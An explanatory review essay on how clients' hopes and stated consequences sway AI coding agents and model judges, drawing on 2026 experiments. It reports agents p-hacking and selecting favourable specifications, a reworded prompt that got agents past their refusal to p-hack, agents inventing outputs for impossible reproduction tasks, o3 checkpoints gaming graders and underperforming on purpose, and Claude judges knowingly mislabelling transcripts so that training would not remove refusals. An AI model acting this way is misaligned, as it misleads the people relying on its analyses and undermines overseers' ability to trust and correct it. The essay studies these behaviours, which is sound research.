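If there is no true effect and each specification is an independent test at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 40% for 10 specifications and over 99% for 100. Specifications that use the same data overlap, so the real probabilities are lower, but an analyst can often find the result a client wants by trying enough specifications, a practice called p-hacking.

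A client's hope could affect the specifications the agent tries, the estimate it reports, its verdict or its tone. Few experiments measure all four. The experiments also differ in whether the prompt only reveals the client's hope or orders the agent to satisfy it.

### Orders to find support

In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents, which write and run their own programs, the data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. They used eight prompts, which combined two ways of framing the research with four levels of pressure for a significant result. They ran 640 sessions, an average of ten for each combination of agent, dataset and prompt.

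In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) write that the two agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompts. When a prompt openly asked for significant results, the agents refused and called the request scientific misconduct. But when a prompt presented a search through specifications as a way of reporting uncertainty, both agents searched systematically and their estimates grew, especially where the research design left the most room for choice.

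The agents refused the open request, so they evidently understood what the client wanted. The reworded request succeeded because it made searching through specifications look like good practice, but this is good practice only when the analyst reports every specification.

Bertran and colleagues tested a wider range of instructions in 4,946 runs, using four models and three datasets. Besides the red-card data, the agents analysed a randomised trial of whether AI help slows programmers down and a survey on television news and political views. Each agent had to estimate the same quantity and then say whether the hypothesis was supported. A separate model checked the full record of each run to judge whether its method was sound.

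| Instructions | What they told the agent | Runs excluded by the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | The hypothesis is probably false | 21% |
| Standard | Nothing about the expected result | 23% |
| Positive | The hypothesis is true, and the client needs the analysis for a manuscript | 22% |
| Confirmation-seeking | Search exhaustively for the strongest defensible support | 53% |
| Strong confirmation-seeking | The same, with maximum support as the primary goal | 57% |

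The agent declared the hypothesis supported more often under the strong confirmation-seeking instructions than under the negative ones, by 34 percentage points for the television survey and 66 points for the programming trial. These gaps mostly measure obedience, because the confirmation-seeking prompts told the agent to try many kinds of model, use one-sided tests and present the most supportive specification as the main result. The strong version added, in capitals, that the client didn't care how the agent did it. The difference between the positive and negative instructions, neither of which told the agent to search for a supportive specification, was modest.

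The largest gap came from a randomised trial, so random assignment alone doesn't protect an analysis. Agents still had to decide which background variables to include and how to treat recorded times of zero. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the gaps differed because the underlying effects differed in strength.

Removing the runs that failed the audit narrowed the gap, especially for the programming trial, but did not close it. The auditor could catch an agent that overclaimed or estimated the wrong quantity, but it had less reason to exclude one that tried many acceptable specifications and reported the best. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four analysts. It excluded 48% of its own strong confirmation-seeking runs and 84% of those by Qwen3 Coder. Sonnet may have done better work under pressure, or it may have been more lenient when auditing its own runs.

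### Beliefs and hopes without an order

The positive instructions come closest to what an ordinary client hoping for a result might say. They described the analysis as the last piece of evidence for a paper the client was preparing for a leading journal, and told the agent to expect confirmation. But they also told it to follow sound practice and be open about how strong the confirmation was, which may have offset the effect of the client's hope.

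Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, also found little effect from a belief alone. They had Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents made by Anthropic and OpenAI, test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. In one condition, they told the agent in its prompt that it was a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduces this support. Each agent's average estimate was −0.008 standard deviations without the belief and −0.007 with it. Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 2 of 20 runs without the belief and 5 of 20 with it, while Codex did so in 3 and 4.

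The experiment had so few runs that it could easily have missed a moderate effect on verdicts. Claude Code's total would have had to rise from 2 to about 9 for a standard test to distinguish the change from chance.

The agents' methods changed somewhat with the stated belief, but not consistently. Claude Code tended to include more countries and Codex tended to add more controls, and the two agents' changes were uncorrelated across 193 possible choices. None of these changes was statistically detectable on its own.

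Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found a much larger effect of belief on the same immigration question. They gave some agents a short paragraph stating a pro-immigration belief and others the opposite belief. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and did not order any of them to reach a particular result. Each agent fitted ten specifications in each of ten rounds, looked at the results after each round, and then chose one of the 100 to report.

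On average, the two groups' reported effects differed by 0.020, which is two percentage points of support for welfare for each one-point rise in immigrants' share of the population. The gap between human teams with opposing views was 0.028. The agents also differed on whether coffee is good for health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the mix of gut bacteria affects body weight. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration data to remove any real relationship, a gap of 0.008 remained, which can only have come from the agents' choices.

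The two groups of agents had almost identical results in the first round and gradually diverged. When a simple analysis suggested that immigration slightly reduced support for welfare, an agent with the anti-immigration belief treated this as evidence for its view. A pro-immigration agent with nearly the same estimate suspected that differences between countries had distorted it, and added controls for them. Such controls are often sensible, but the agent's only reason to look for a problem was that the estimate contradicted its belief. The gap widened again when the agents chose which specification to report.

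Readers of the final reports would have had trouble spotting this. A model that reviewed only a summary of each specification found no major error in 137 of 160, or 86%, and passed both sides at similar rates. In a sample of 40 analyses, at least two of three trained statisticians found no major error in 31. But the statisticians often disagreed with one another, so their approval is not a precise standard.

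Several differences in design could explain why Miao and colleagues found an effect and Alizadeh and colleagues did not. Miao and colleagues compared two opposing beliefs, while Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with a neutral prompt, which would roughly halve the gap. Agents in the Miao experiment had to complete ten rounds and chose new specifications after seeing earlier results, whereas those in the Alizadeh experiment wrote a plan before they began. Alizadeh and colleagues also report averages over every specification an agent ran, which would not show any bias in which specification it preferred. No experiment has varied these features one at a time.

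Bertran and colleagues fixed the quantity to be estimated, but this is a less likely explanation because Miao and colleagues still found similar gaps when they did the same. They also found similar gaps when they replaced Claude Code with Codex.

In both immigration experiments, the prompt attributed the belief to the agent itself, so they are closer to Rosenthal's work on experimenters who expect a result than to a test of demand from a client. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) test the effect of a client's hope more directly. They gave models cues about the desired outcome without asserting that anything was true. Fourteen models analysed invented data on prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which had gone through a merger. Allen and Peterson knew the right answer because they had built the merger's effect into the data.

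Allen and Peterson found that cues about the desired outcome shifted models' conclusions away from the truth. The models most likely to be right under a neutral prompt were often the ones that shifted most. Allen and Peterson suggest that a more capable model can find more ways to analyse the data and can better infer which result a client wants. Part of the pattern may also arise because a model that is rarely right under a neutral prompt has few correct conclusions to lose. Under either explanation, a high score on a neutral test doesn't guarantee that a client's hopes won't sway a model's conclusions.

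### The same estimates with a different verdict

Alizadeh and colleagues also ordered the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy. Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 2 of 20 under the neutral prompt. Codex's count rose from 3 runs to 5. But the share of Claude Code's estimates that were significant in the hoped-for direction rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, a change within the margin of error, and Codex's share barely changed.

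Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the order affected how Claude Code interpreted its estimates but not how it produced them. They separate a design layer, where the agent chooses its methods, from a verdict layer, where it decides what the estimates mean. The distinction is useful because someone who checked only the estimates would have thought the order had almost no effect.

But the figures cover all the estimates an agent produced, whether or not it relied on them. If the marketplace's analyst runs 50 specifications and bases its report on the most favourable, the spread of all 50 is the same as if it had chosen one at random, even though the client reads a different number. So the order may have affected which results the agents selected as well as how they interpreted them. Miao and colleagues similarly found that agents' beliefs affected which specification they reported.

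Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's new verdicts mainly to missing decision rules. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of its 20 plans specified what would count as support, such as at least four of six estimates being negative and significant. Under the order, only 8 of 20 did, and at least 10 of the 12 runs without such a rule reported support.

The remaining runs make this explanation doubtful. Only 12 of Claude Code's runs under the order lacked a rule, so at least 6 of the 18 supportive verdicts must have come from the 8 runs that had one. Under the neutral prompt, none of its 11 runs with a rule reported support. Having a rule was therefore not enough to hold Claude Code to its earlier verdict. Nor was a rule necessary for Codex to resist, since its verdicts hardly changed even though it never wrote a rule under the neutral prompt and seldom did under the order.

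In three runs, Claude Code visibly loosened its standard. In one of them, it chose a rule after seeing that 16 of 18 estimates pointed in the hoped-for direction, and then declared support. Counting directions ignores whether each estimate is distinguishable from zero.

Human analysts in the earlier project showed a different pattern. Teams with anti-immigration views estimated an effect of −0.013 standard deviations on average, compared with −0.001 for neutral teams, but the same number in each group, 2 of 24, declared the hypothesis supported. Nobody had ordered them to select favourable results, so we can't tell whether people would have complied as readily as Claude Code.

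Selection of this kind can produce false findings even without a preferred direction. *Inference After Coding Agents* proposes a statistical correction for selective reporting. It found that, on simulated data with no real effects, Claude Sonnet reported significant results in 74% of runs and the stronger Claude Opus in 54%. A client can also introduce selection before the analysis begins by choosing among prompts for labelling the data.

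### Agents that already have the published answer

When an agent is asked to reproduce a published study, the client hopes for a specific number. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* gave Claude Code and Codex 221 tasks based on 54 papers. Ten of the tasks lacked essential data or code, so the right answer was that the result could not be reproduced.

The agents had only the code and data in the first condition and also had the published paper in the second. The third condition added an instruction to try defensible approaches and choose results close to the published ones.

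| Materials | All tasks, Claude Code | All tasks, Codex | Impossible tasks, Claude Code | Impossible tasks, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 93.4% | 62.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Code, data and paper | 94.5% | 65.4% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Code, data, paper and order | 94.1% | 74.1% | 70.0% | 60.0% |

Both agents were more accurate overall with the order than with code and data alone. On the impossible tasks, they often used numbers from the paper to invent an output they could not have computed without the missing data. A client who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed this, because the impossible tasks made up less than 5% of the total.

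The study attributes these inventions to the order, but its table suggests that the paper was the cause for Claude Code. The agent's accuracy on the impossible tasks had already fallen to 63.3% when it only had the paper to read, and was slightly higher when the order was added. The order does seem to have mattered for Codex, whose accuracy fell from 90% with the paper alone to 60% with both. These percentages come from three attempts at each of 10 tasks, so Claude Code's apparent improvement is a difference of two answers, and Codex's decline is a difference of nine.

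Codex was more accurate on the other tasks largely because it gave up less often. It failed to produce an answer in 17.8% of cases with code and data alone, 12.2% with the paper, and 0.5% with the order. A client's evident wish for an answer can therefore lead an agent to fix a broken program, but also to supply an answer when it should report that there isn't one.

The accuracy figures may also overstate how well both agents performed. The published number was the right answer for the reproducible tasks, so an agent that copied it or searched for a specification that matched it would score as well as one that ran the code faithfully. Copying gives a wrong answer only on the impossible tasks.

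### Changes of fact and changes of tone

In the experiments described so far, agents chose their own analyses. Balani and Panda instead gave a model a finished summary of results and asked it only to report what the results meant. Each of four summaries had a different pattern: a real effect, an apparent effect that response length could explain (a confound), a null result from a large sample, and a null result from a sample too small to settle the question.

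The model received each summary with one of four requests: to describe it neutrally, to be completely honest, to search persistently for significance and argue for it persuasively, or to be as "brutally critical as possible". It produced 30 responses for each combination of summary and request, or 480 in all. A model given the correct interpretation then judged whether each response had changed the facts or the tone.

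| Share of responses with a factual error | Neutral | Honest | Search for significance | Brutally critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0% | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| Confounded effect | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Null, large sample | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Null, small sample | 3% | 13% | 100% | 70% |

Balani and Panda emphasise the 97% and 100% cells, which account for 59 of about 88 factual errors. The 70% cell adds another 21, so most of the errors are in three cells, all under requests that ordered a one-sided search.

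When told to criticise a real effect, the model cast doubt on it by pointing to the sample size or to how similar the results were across tasks. It was following instructions to ignore positive interpretations. The request also does not establish that the client hoped for bad news, since researchers often ask for harsh criticism so they can fix a paper's weaknesses before submitting it.

The 100% cell is stranger because most responses erred in the opposite direction from what the client wanted. The client had asked for the strongest possible case that the results were meaningful, but most responses described the result as a clean or credible null, even though the sample was too small to rule out an effect. The model may have responded against an obvious cue, as Orne suspected people do, or it may have reduced a complicated answer to a simple one. In the same kind of cell, responses were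 wrong 13% of the time with the request for honesty and 3% of the time with the neutral request, though that is a difference of only three responses.

Balani and Panda say that a confound in the data blocked the effect of the requests. This is partly because a brutally critical reading of confounded data is correct, so asking for one can't produce a factual error. The request to search for significance is a more informative test, and the model resisted it in all 30 responses.

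The tone of the responses changed much more often than the facts they reported. The critical request changed the tone in 83% to 100% of responses, depending on the pattern. The request for significance changed it in 90% of responses about the large-sample null, with no factual errors. The study calls these shifts "tone-only", but the judging model could also label the same response as factually wrong. It did so for nearly all the critical reports on the real effect, so in those reports the facts changed along with the tone.

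Many of the tone shifts may not have favoured the client. A separate check flagged only 5 of the 480 responses for making a result look better than it was, while the request for significance changed the tone of about 74. Unless the two checks were inconsistent, these shifts usually made the response more emphatic but not more favourable. Each data pattern also had only one summary, so 30 responses show how consistently the model treated that summary, but not how it would treat other data of the same kind.

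### Where the pull acts

An order most clearly affects what an agent selects and concludes. Claude Code's verdicts reversed while its full set of estimates changed little, and the agents in Bertran and colleagues' experiment reported far more support when told to search for it. A client's hope alone has a less certain effect. It can build up through many small choices of method when the agent sees each result before deciding what to try next, as in Miao and colleagues' experiment, but it had little effect in two others. Tone changes most easily, though not always in the direction the client hopes for.

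The method, the estimate and the conclusion need separate checks. Auditing the method won't reveal that an agent discarded 99 other acceptable specifications, and examining all the estimates won't reveal that its conclusion ignores most of them. Comparing a reported result with the alternatives can help. Miao and colleagues used agents to sample the range of plausible analyses for the immigration question and found that 13.5% of the human analyses fell in the most extreme 5%.

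The marketplace's judge has fewer ways to produce the result its operator prefers than the marketplace's analyst does. It reads one listing and returns one label, so it can't try 100 specifications and report the best. It can still change how much evidence it requires, which is the step where Claude Code was most compliant. Operators can also do a similar search themselves, by running the same judge with several prompts and keeping the set of labels that looks best.

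## Evidence that models infer a wish nobody has stated

Most experiments on models as judges and analysts give the model an explicit cue, such as an expert's verdict or an order to find support, so it has little to infer. A test of inference needs a prompt that omits the preferred verdict but describes the operator's role or purpose well enough for a reader to deduce it. If the model infers the wish, its verdicts should shift toward the opposite answer when the experimenter reverses the operator's role.

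Suppose two law firms use the same language model to label emails in a lawsuit over a faulty heater. One firm represents the customer who is suing, and the other represents the manufacturer. Their prompts describe the dispute and the labelling rules in the same words and differ only in which side the firm represents.

| Question about each email | Plaintiff's firm hopes for | Defendant's firm hopes for |
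|---|---|---|
| Does it show that the manufacturer knew about the fault? | Yes | No |
| Does it show that the customer ignored a safety warning? | No | Yes |

The experimenter needs both questions because naming one side might make "yes" more likely for an unrelated reason. For each question:

role effect = P(yes | plaintiff's firm) − P(yes | defendant's firm)

If models infer what the plaintiff's firm wants, the effect should be positive for the question about the fault and negative for the question about the warning. A general tendency to say yes to the firm would make both effects positive.

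The models that Gema and colleagues tested could usually name a person's preferred side when asked, so models have some of the ability needed to infer an unstated wish. But a model acting as a judge might never make that inference unless asked to.

### Recovering the other half of a question

In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) tested whether people and models can infer the unstated alternative behind a "why" question, which they call its foil. For example, when someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he answered that the money was there. He explained why he chose banks over other places, but the questioner presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything at all.

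One study used 15 short scenes. In one, Sally opens a window in a hot room and somebody asks why. The question could mean why Sally opened it rather than Frank, or why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead. One group of people picked which of three alternatives the questioner had in mind. Other groups judged what might happen next, which alternative was closest to what happened, or what could have happened instead. The first group's choices most closely matched the judgments of what could have happened instead (a correlation of 0.82, against 0.58 for what might happen next). People seem to use the outcome to work out what the questioner found surprising.

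Llama 3.1 70B picked the most common human answer in 12 of the 15 scenes, and GPT-5.2 did so in 10. Two much smaller models matched it in 6 and 5, and guessing would give about 5. Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that the models do not make inferences the way people do, partly because the models' choices were poorly connected to their own judgments of what could have happened instead.

One of their measures makes the larger models look worse than they are. It compares the spread of a model's answers over 50 attempts with the spread of people's answers, and a lower score is better. Llama scored 1.65, while choosing at random would score 1.10. But a model that always gave the answer favoured by 70% of people would score about 1.40, because the measure heavily penalises never giving the less popular answers.

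The larger models can therefore often infer something a questioner left unsaid, even when they must reply with a single letter and cannot reason in writing first. The task still differs considerably from inferring an operator's wish, because the prompt asked outright what the questioner meant, and what surprises a questioner may not be what they hope to hear.

### Acting out a famous result

A model can also infer what a researcher expects from the name of an experiment. In Solomon Asch's conformity studies, participants said which of three lines matched another line after several actors all gave the same wrong answer. About a third of participants went along with the actors. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) gave models a text version with five scripted participants. Some prompts called it a replication of the Asch conformity experiment, and others presented it as a routine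 group task.

OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B never conformed in the routine version, but it conformed in 83% of trials when the prompt named the experiment. It often stated the correct answer and then overrode it to follow the group, so it hadn't misjudged the lines. Two Llama models almost never conformed in either version.

The name "conformity" is close to an instruction, so Bose's results on framing are better evidence of inference. People tend to choose a sure outcome when a problem describes lives saved, and a gamble when it describes the same outcomes as lives lost. Without the name of the experiment, gpt-oss-120B nearly always chose the sure outcome under both descriptions. With the name, it chose the sure outcome 99% of the time when the problem described lives saved and 38% of the time when it described lives lost. The word "framing" does not indicate which description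 should favour the gamble, so the model probably relied on what it had learned about the human result.

The effect was larger in an invented scenario, at 79 percentage points instead of 62, so the model was not just repeating a memorised statistic. But Bose used only one scenario of each kind and tested framing on only one model.

A model that recognises a textbook experiment does not always act out its result. People often continue a failing project because they have already spent money on it, which is called the sunk cost fallacy. Naming a sunk cost experiment did not produce this effect in gpt-oss-120B. Naming an anchoring study also did not make the model's estimates of familiar quantities drift towards an irrelevant number, as people's estimates do.

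These results make replications of classic psychology experiments hard to interpret. If a model conforms like Asch's participants, it may be susceptible to group pressure, it may have recognised the study and played the expected part, or it may be reproducing memorised text. Bose found a likely case of memorisation in Llama 3.3 70B. When the prompt named the experiment and described the model as warm and cooperative, the model conformed in 46% of trials with lines, but in only 4% when Bose replaced the lines with invented strings of symbols.

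Bose has not yet tested whether models respond to a famous experimental design when nobody names it, or whether giving it the wrong name changes how they respond. Calling a conformity task a study of anchoring, for example, would help show whether models recognize the experiment or follow a word in its title.

### Serving the grader instead of the user

Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model may learn to do what the grader rewards even when users or developers want something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because the grader usually rewards what the developers want.

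To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards a compact way of building lists in Python code, while users prefer a longer way. The other copy learned the reverse. Both then did the same programming tasks, with prompts that did not state these preferences. For a given style of code:

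grader gap = rate of the style when the grader wants it and users don't − rate of the style when users want it and the grader doesn't

The researchers applied the method to checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of OpenAI's o3 model from before its safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. Gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

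In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time if it had learned the reverse. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

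The 87% should be read against the baseline. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper, reports that the late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before it had seen any of the documents. The documents that favoured finishing the task therefore barely changed its behaviour, and most of the gap came from the copy that learned to expect a reward for honesty. The researchers suspect that all the documents made honesty more prominent, which would have lowered both rates.

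This experiment meets two of the conditions for showing inference, since the prompt omits the preference and reversing the belief changes the behaviour. But the documents had stated the grader's preference, so the model only had to recall and apply it, not deduce it from anyone's role.

The researchers' preliminary work produced a result closer to true inference. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it only that a fictional European law favoured the compact style. The model reasoned that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted that style. Models trained to please other parties also shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. Højmark and colleagues called this belief transfer, treated it as a flaw, and designed the two-sided documents to remove it. For a study of demand characteristics, however, it is the effect of interest,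 because nobody had told the model what the leadership wanted. The evidence is preliminary, and the models may have applied a newly learned preference to other parties without reasoning about what each would want.

The researchers put the preferences in training documents because they expected that stating them in the prompt would not work as a test. In examples they selected, models recognised a stated conflict between grader and user as a test, and one sided with the user because it thought graders would reward that choice. A judge could likewise recognise a test when an experimenter tells it that the operator hopes for few violations. If it ignores that hope, it may be judging independently, or it may have inferred that the experimenter wants to see it resist.

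The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it identified the right party on short Python tasks. A commenter in *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, an online discussion of the paper, points out that the method was less successful on three broader sets of tasks, where a model trained to please users showed little or no preference for them over the grader. The researchers agree there that the method could be used to study sycophancy, which they have not yet tried.

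### How training could teach a model to guess

Ordinary training could teach a model to guess what its assessors want without giving it any hidden goal. A model's training text includes descriptions of how developers train and test models, so the model can begin reinforcement learning with some idea of what graders reward. Some of its attempts will include guesses about the grading, and a good guess earns a higher score whenever the grader measures something slightly different from what its designers intended. Training then makes guessing more common. The model would be like a volunteer in Orne's laboratory who had read the experimenter's papers and received a small reward for each correct guess.

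The rival explanation is scheming, in which a model has goals its developers would reject and manipulates its training or tests to protect those goals. The two explanations conflict most directly on the behavior of the o3 checkpoints.

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026) studied how the checkpoints' written reasoning changed during reinforcement learning that included no alignment tasks. They use "metagaming" for reasoning about scoring or oversight that is not part of the task's scenario. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. On these tests, the share of responses that mentioned alignment testing rose from 2% to 20.6%. On ability tests it stayed at zero, although metagaming overall rose on both kinds of test. The researchers also looked for signs of a malicious persona and found none.

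The evidence above fits a model that has learned to guess what is wanted, but a test of deliberate underperformance fits less well. The model mentioned evaluation more often as training went on when the prompt warned that a high score would block its deployment, but not when a low score would. A model that was only trying to work out how it would be graded should have considered this in both versions, though the warning about high scores may have looked more like a safety test. The released o3 also underperformed more often than the late checkpoint (10.8% of responses versus 1.7%), seemingly in part because of the threat to its deployment or abilities.

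A model can underperform deliberately because it wrongly guesses that it is meant to. In an online comment, Højmark describes a related model that often seemed to conclude it was supposed to do badly, and did so. Højmark adds that an earlier draft of the original research on these models called the pattern "reward process sycophancy", so the researchers had considered an explanation close to demand characteristics as well as scheming.

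How often models reason this way cannot settle the dispute, because the reasoning does not necessarily affect what they do. In a test of whether the model would falsify its answers to a survey, reasoning about rewards increased during training, but the rate of misbehaviour ended about where it had started. The experiments with invented documents are better evidence that beliefs about the grader change behaviour, but they do not show where the tendency comes from. To test whether it comes from texts about AI training, researchers would need to compare models trained with and without such texts.

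Another dispute is about how flexible the tendency is. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, an online post, distinguishes habits learned in training from a flexible pursuit of reward. A habit persists even when a user makes clear that they dislike it, so it involves no inference about what this user wants. One of the metagaming researchers replied that the evidence increasingly favours flexible pursuit, citing the experiments with invented documents. The post's author accepted that models adapt to beliefs about their grader, but maintained that the behaviour depends on context.

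Metagaming was rarely detected in everyday use, which supports the point about context. OpenAI's researchers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal coding conversations and 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies. They could count only the metagaming that models wrote down. Judging also looks more like a test than most conversations do, so these rates may not apply to model judges.

### Judges that work against the use of their labels

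A judge that works out how its labels will be used may use that knowledge against the operator. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, asked judges whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. In all 18 transcripts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused on ethical grounds to help with experiments designed to distress AI systems or with the surveillance of citizens, so the correct label was "non-compliant".

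One prompt told the judge that developers would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" to discourage similar behaviour in future models, so an honest label would help train away the refusals. A reversed prompt attached the same consequence to the label "compliant", so an honest label would protect the refusals. A third prompt stated no consequence.

| Share of wrong labels | Honest label discourages refusals | No stated consequence | Honest label protects refusals |
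|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 27.8% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 18.9% | 3.3% |

These shifts are far larger than the few points Gupta and colleagues found when they varied the stated consequences of a score. Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about matters that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, which probably explains part of the difference. Judges from four other developers mislabelled between 1% and 14% of cases under the first prompt, but they might behave differently with transcripts that involved their own values.

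Some of the errors came from a loophole in the question, which let a judge argue that a refusal complied with the developer's broader principles even though it defied the operator. When Lynch and colleagues closed the loophole by defining any refusal as non-compliant, Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels fell from 85.6% to 6.7%, mostly because it stopped returning a valid label. In a separate test that kept the original question but let judges decline to label a transcript, the Claude judges still gave wrong labels in 4% to 27% of cases under the first prompt.

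A judge can also describe the evidence correctly and then mislabel it. In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 tested a model in a simulated workplace, then wrote a report and chose a label. In one run, it accurately reported that the model had refused to run an experiment, but chose the label "compliant". It chose the wrong label in all ten runs when an honest label would discourage refusals, and in none when the consequence was reversed.

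The closest human parallel to the Claude judges is Weber and Cook's negative participant, who tries to undermine the study. Both have to work out what their answers will be used for before they can interfere. But a participant who simply wanted to spoil the results would have given wrong labels under both prompts. The Claude judges mostly gave wrong labels when honest ones would discourage behaviour they approved of, so they were opposing a particular outcome rather than the operator in general.

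Judges that defied the wish implied by the prompt may still have been trying to please someone else. One labelled the refusing model compliant because, it reasoned, the model had followed "Anthropic's real instructions". This judge put a wish that it attributed to its developer ahead of the operator's. In Weber and Cook's terms, it was a negative participant towards the operator and a good participant towards Anthropic.

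### Changing only who the operator is

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues isolated the effect of the client on forensic experts by varying which side hired them. Neither Højmark and colleagues nor Lynch and colleagues ran the equivalent test on models. Lynch and colleagues told each judge that it worked for its own developer, so no Claude judge was told it was labelling transcripts for OpenAI. Swapping the company names would help show whether the judges were protecting refusals in general or following what they inferred Anthropic wanted.

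Lynch and colleagues tested the effect of stating a role without a purpose. One prompt described the judge as an automated classifier in a developer's training pipeline but did not say what the labels were for. Another omitted that sentence. Across four Claude judges, the average rate of wrong labels was 26% with the sentence and 24% without it. Stating that non-compliant transcripts would serve as negative examples raised the average to 76%. The role alone had a clear effect only on Opus 4.7, whose rate of wrong labels rose from 9% to 26%.

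Most of these judges therefore seem to have inferred little from their role. But working in a training pipeline does not clearly favor either label, so the judges had no obvious wish to infer. A company selling its business and a prospective buyer have clearer and opposite interests in whether a judge finds serious risks in the seller's contracts. An experimenter could keep the contracts and the definition of a serious risk the same, and change only which company the judge is told has hired it. A third prompt naming a neutral operator, such as a court, would serve as a baseline to show whether the judge leaned further towards the seller or the buyer.

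## Evidence on why models conform

When a judge's verdict moves towards the operator's preferred answer, there are three possible explanations, which make different predictions. The judge may have treated the cue as information and sensibly revised its opinion. It may have learned in training to agree with people regardless of the evidence. Or it may have reached the right verdict and then replaced it at a late stage.

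| Explanation | What should affect the size of the shift | Effect of a bare wish |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable updating | How reliable the source is, and how sure the judge was beforehand | None, unless wishes track the truth |
| Learned agreement | Whether the view belongs to the person the model serves, and how developers trained the model | A shift towards the wish |
| Late override | Changes to the last stages of the model's processing | A shift, with traces of the original verdict in the model's internal activity or written reasoning |

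A late override describes how a verdict changes but not why, so it could accompany either sensible updating or a habit of agreement.

### What a reasonable judge would do

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives a benchmark for how far a cue should move a judge:

odds after the cue = odds before the cue × strength of the evidence

Suppose the marketplace's judge gives a listing 9-to-1 odds of complying, then is given a note that a human reviewer failed it. The reviewer fails 80% of bad listings and 20% of good ones, so the note is 4-to-1 evidence against the listing. The odds fall to 9 to 4, a 69% chance that the listing complies, and the judge should still pass it. If the judge had started at 3 to 1, the odds would fall to 3 to 4, or 43%, and the judge should fail the listing. Both calculations assume that the reviewer and the judge make their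 mistakes independently.

The same arithmetic makes over-trust hard to defend. The judge that deferred to an expert about the 200 customer records went from 0.99 confidence in a pass to 0.7 confidence in a fail. If those figures are probabilities, the note would have to shift the odds by a factor of about 231, so the expert would have to be right more than 99.5% of the time.

A manager's hope for few violations is not in itself evidence about a listing. If managers hope for few violations whatever the listings contain, they are as likely to express that hope when a listing is good as when it is bad, so the odds that it breaks the rules should not change. The hope would be informative only if it depended on the facts, for instance if managers expressed it mainly when they knew that most sellers were honest.

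A stated consequence can change the right verdict without changing the odds. Let p be the probability that a listing breaks the rules. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false alarm), and passing it has an expected cost of p × C(miss). Flagging is cheaper when p is above the threshold:

t = C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]

If a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, t, the probability of a violation above which the judge should flag a listing, is 50%. If sellers lose their accounts when a listing fails, the operator might consider a false alarm four times as bad as a miss, which raises t to 80%. A judge that thinks a listing is 60% likely to break the rules should flag it at the 50% threshold but pass it at 80%. So a judge that becomes more lenient after a remark about lost accounts may be accounting for the harm of a false alarm rather than trying to please anyone.

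Models follow this logic only in part. Telling a judge that high-scoring models will reach millions of users makes a miss more harmful, so the judge should flag more, but Gupta and colleagues' judges tended to flag less on HarmBench. Shahriar and colleagues' code auditors flagged much less after a remark about delays, as the formula predicts, but hardly reacted to a remark about the damage a missed flaw could cause.

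Asking judges for a probability as well as a verdict would help separate these effects. A stated consequence should change the verdict but not the probability, and a stated preference alone should change neither.

### Updating or deference

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that deference to a user's false belief is an excess of a useful tendency to revise answers when new information arrives. They gave four frontier models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, multiple-choice questions that the models had already answered correctly. They then added a sentence endorsing a wrong answer and varied its source.

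The models adopted the wrong answer far more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a lookup tool, than when the user merely believed it. They also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%. When a user and a more trustworthy source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. These results suggest that the models were updating on evidence. But an unsupported claim had somewhat more influence when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, so a learned tendency to agree with users may also contribute.

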